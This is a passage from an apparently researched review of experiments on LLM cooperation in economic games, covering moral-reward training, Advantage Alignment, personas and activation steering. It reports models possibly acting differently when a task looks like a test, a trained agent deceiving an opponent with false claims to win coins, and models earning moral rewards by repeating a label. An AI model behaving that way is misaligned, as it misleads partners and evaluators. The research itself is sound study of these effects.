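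Adding the sentence "This is a prisoner's dilemma" to a random half of the disguised prompts would test whether recognising the game changes how much a model cooperates. If the sentence changes cooperation, the model's behaviour depended on the disguise. If it doesn't, the model either recognised the game anyway or plays the same way whether or not it recognises it, and changing the payoffs would help tell these apart. Comparing runs that name the game with runs that don't would be a poor test, because a model may name the game more often when it is already reasoning strategically.

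A model may also recognise that it is being tested, whatever the game. *GT-HarmBench* provides indirect evidence that this could affect cooperation, since several of its models cooperated only when the scenario lacked payoff numbers and other signs of a formal game. Such a model might treat a payoff table as a textbook exercise and defect because it takes that to be the correct answer. Defecting in apparent exercises and cooperating elsewhere would be a stable pattern, and arguably a reasonable one, since students also answer exam questions about selfish players without becoming selfish.

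If models behave differently when a task looks like an exercise, that would still be a serious problem for the experiments, because nearly all of them use payoff tables, stated rules and numbered rounds. They would measure how a model solves exercises, while companies want to know how it will treat a supplier or a rival's agent. To test for this, researchers could place the same incentives in an ordinary task, such as two purchasing agents sharing a limited stock over several weeks, and tell half of the models that the task is an exercise. A model whose cooperation depends on being told this needs testing in conditions as close as possible to its actual work.

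## Does trained cooperation carry over to other games and wordings?

Training can help distinguish a disposition to cooperate from a response to surface cues, because the researchers know which behaviour they rewarded and which prompts they used. A model that learns to cooperate in one game but stops when the labels change has learned to respond to a cue. If it keeps cooperating in new games, with new partners and under new wordings, it probably learned something more general.

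### Rewards for moral choices

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that earned the most. They compared several rewards:

- The selfish reward is the model's own points.
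- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points.
- The deontological reward, based on a rule, is a penalty for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round.

The moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy learned in earlier training. The researchers then tested the models on four new games, including the stag hunt, with new action labels, and some of the moral strategies carried over.

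However, a model can satisfy both moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma by always cooperating. With the usual payoffs, cooperating earns the pair 6 points against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting earns them 5 and 2. Always cooperating therefore earns the highest utilitarian reward and never breaks the deontological rule. If one label always means cooperation, a model can earn the full reward by repeating that label without reading the payoffs.

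Further tests by Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models did rely on such a habit. When the researchers swapped the labels used in training or reversed the payoff matrix, the models' apparent morality flipped. When they reworded the prompts and left out the payoffs, the models chose almost at random. The near-random choices are less worrying, because a player who doesn't know the payoffs has less information to base a choice on.

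Changing only the labels can't rule out a learned habit, because a model that chooses by position will still appear moral if the cooperative option keeps its place in the payoff table. *MoralReason* (2025) adds that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the models generalise.

### What ordinary training teaches

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied models that learn by playing each other for their own points. One of their three games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma that labelled the options A and B and didn't name the game. In another, Split No-Comm, two players who can't talk divide hats, books and balls that they may value differently.

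The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide 10 coins each round, and their private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who values a coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. They exchange messages and then each state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than 10 in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their demands.

If the player with the higher value takes all the coins, the pair earns 100 points. Each player has the higher value in about half the rounds, so each earns an average of 50 points a round. If both players always demand all the coins, each gets 5, and the pair earns 50 + 5 = 55 points, or an average of 27.5 each.

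After training, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all played greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they had been more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. The models were not rewarded for harming a partner, but their rewards did not account for how their greed would affect the partner's later behaviour.

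### Training a model to reciprocate

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted an existing method called Advantage Alignment. A move's advantage, A, measures how much better the player did after that move than it would have been expected to do on average. Ordinary training makes moves with a high advantage more likely. For player 1's move in round t, the new method replaces A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ.

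Here A²ₜ is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ gives more weight to recent rounds. The sum measures how well player 1 has been doing so far. The added term favours moves that help the other player when the sum is positive and moves that hurt them when it is negative, so the model learns something close to tit-for-tat.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way eight times for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with its own copy and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, it lost only the first round. The table shows the average points per round against greedy opponents in the other two games:

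| | Split No-Comm: agent | Split No-Comm: greedy opponent | Trust-and-Split: agent | Trust-and-Split: greedy opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 68.3 | 141.7 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Another greedy agent | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy opponents and still earned 109.8 and 41.6 points when playing copies of themselves. They also exploited agents that always cooperated, earning 134 points to the cooperator's 102.7 in Split No-Comm. They had learned to reciprocate, but not to value the other player's points for their own sake.

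A harder test was to train a new agent to beat a fixed opponent in Trust-and-Split. When the opponent was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning effort set to low, the new agent learned to demand more coins by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. The new agent found no profitable trick against the Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate with them.

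This is good evidence that the trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar partners. It doesn't show transfer to other games or wordings, because each agent played only the game it had trained on. The researchers noticed that behaviour could depend on the format used to ask for an action, and settled on one format. Training also failed in some cases. Agents in two of the eight runs became greedy, and all three attempts with Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split ended in malformed output.

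### Effects on games outside the training

*Pedagogical Games* reports the widest transfer. Training a model on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. The effect appeared only after training on repeated public-goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability. A cue tied to one label would probably not have helped in environments so different from the training games.

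General training can also reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models as base models, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven kinds of dilemma for 200 rounds, with access to either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

In the six games with two options, showing 40 rounds instead of 2 reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after the first stage of training and 11 after the second. With 40 rounds visible, the trained models also cooperated less on average than the base models in each of these games. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, the cooperation rate was 54% in the base models, 16% after the first stage and 12% after the second.

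Training can change cooperation in the same direction across several games. But the base models' cooperation in this dilemma stayed between 53% and 54% at every payoff tested, so some of it may have been near-random choice rather than a tendency to cooperate. In the symmetric two-option games, the trained models generally responded more to the payoffs than the base models did, so training may have reduced cooperation partly by making the models more sensitive to incentives.

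### Personas as a lighter method

Adding a persona to the prompt takes fewer resources than training a model, and the same persona can be used in any game. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) wrote 15 personas, three for each of five attitudes. The personas included a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader", and they left out payoffs so that they would work in different games.

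The published version, Phelps and Russell (2025), reports results for three versions of GPT-3.5, which is long outdated. The models played a six-round prisoner's dilemma against four simple programs, and a dictator game. Each persona appeared in 30 random combinations of features such as labels, the order of options, capital letters and whether the model had to explain its choice.

| Persona | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
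|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Neutral | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The personas ranked in the same order in both games, and because labels and layouts were varied at random, it is unlikely that any one of them caused this. But both games used a cover story about investing with a partner and included an instruction for the model to act in line with its role. In another test, replacing the word "investment" with "donation" or leaving it out had modest effects.

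The personas' effects also depended on the model. With the newest version of GPT-3.5, altruistic players cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever their partner did, while with the older versions they cooperated less with uncooperative partners. A very different story can remove a persona's effect entirely, as the criminal interrogation did with Qwen3. Similarly, when Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to reciprocate, the instruction worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the two games about dividing items.

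### Adjusting a model's activations

Steering, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried on Llama-3-8B, does not change the prompt. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as charity and helping colleagues, under altruistic and selfish instructions. They used the two sets of answers to build a direction for altruism, then steered the model along it in six games.

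In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 to $55 out of $100. Offers also rose in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject a split, and in a game about compensating somebody for an earlier loss. Cooperation became more frequent in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers built the direction from everyday dilemmas, so this transfer is broader than transfer between two games with similar payoffs. By contrast, the "cooperation" direction in Llama-3-8B made the model less cooperative in the stag hunt.

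*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that such a direction can work across games. A direction from the dictator game also increased contributions in a public-goods game and investments in a trust game. It barely changed the answers to three unrelated control questions, so it did more than push the model towards larger numbers.

Steering is less dependable for other changes. When Sun and Zhang steered away from altruism, a moderate push made the model slightly more selfish, but a stronger one increased its offers in two games. A direction they built for forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving, yet in the trust game the model sent less money to a partner who had betrayed it. Tests of transfer therefore need to measure the model's choices directly. These results come from one small model in mostly one-shot games, and they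 cover transfer across games but not across wordings of the same game.

### Designing the training games

A designer can discourage a model from always picking the same label by choosing at random which label means cooperation in each game. With the usual payoffs and the utilitarian reward, a model that always picks A would then earn an average of 5.5 against a cooperator and 3.5 against a defector, while a model that reads the payoffs could earn 6 and 5. The order of options, the names of the players, the story and the layout should also vary independently of the payoffs. Otherwise, the model might learn, for example, to defect when it sees a bulleted list.

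This advice is an inference from the label tests and from the sensitivity of untrained models. No published experiment seems to compare the same model trained with fixed wording and with varied wording. The nearest evidence is in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which warns that the limited variety of its training examples may have introduced biases.

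Varying partners has some direct support. Piche and colleagues had their agents play some games against older versions of themselves. Without these opponents, average earnings in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, close to the greedy level, but earnings in Trust-and-Split hardly changed. Older opponents didn't help without the added term for reciprocity, so variety alone was not enough. This comparison had only three runs per version.

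The choice of games also matters, as the difference between group and two-player games in *Pedagogical Games* shows. Using more games does not always help. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), a sequence of increasingly complex games lowered agents' payoffs by 27.4% in a public-goods game with punishment.

Training should also include changes that ought to affect the model's choice, or the model may learn to cooperate everywhere. One example is a public-goods game in which the pot shrinks by half, so that contributing leaves the group poorer. A model that has learned to help the group should keep its coins in that game. The prompt's description of a partner should also sometimes predict how that partner will behave, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore useful information.

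Researchers should keep some labels, stories, layouts and partners, and at least one whole type of game, out of training and use them only for testing. If training raises cooperation from 30% to 90% on familiar prompts but only from 30% to 45% on new wordings of the same games, only a quarter of the gain has carried over. To test whether training on varied wordings helps, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same number of games, one with a single wording and the other with fifty, and compare how much of each copy's gain carries over to the held-out prompts.
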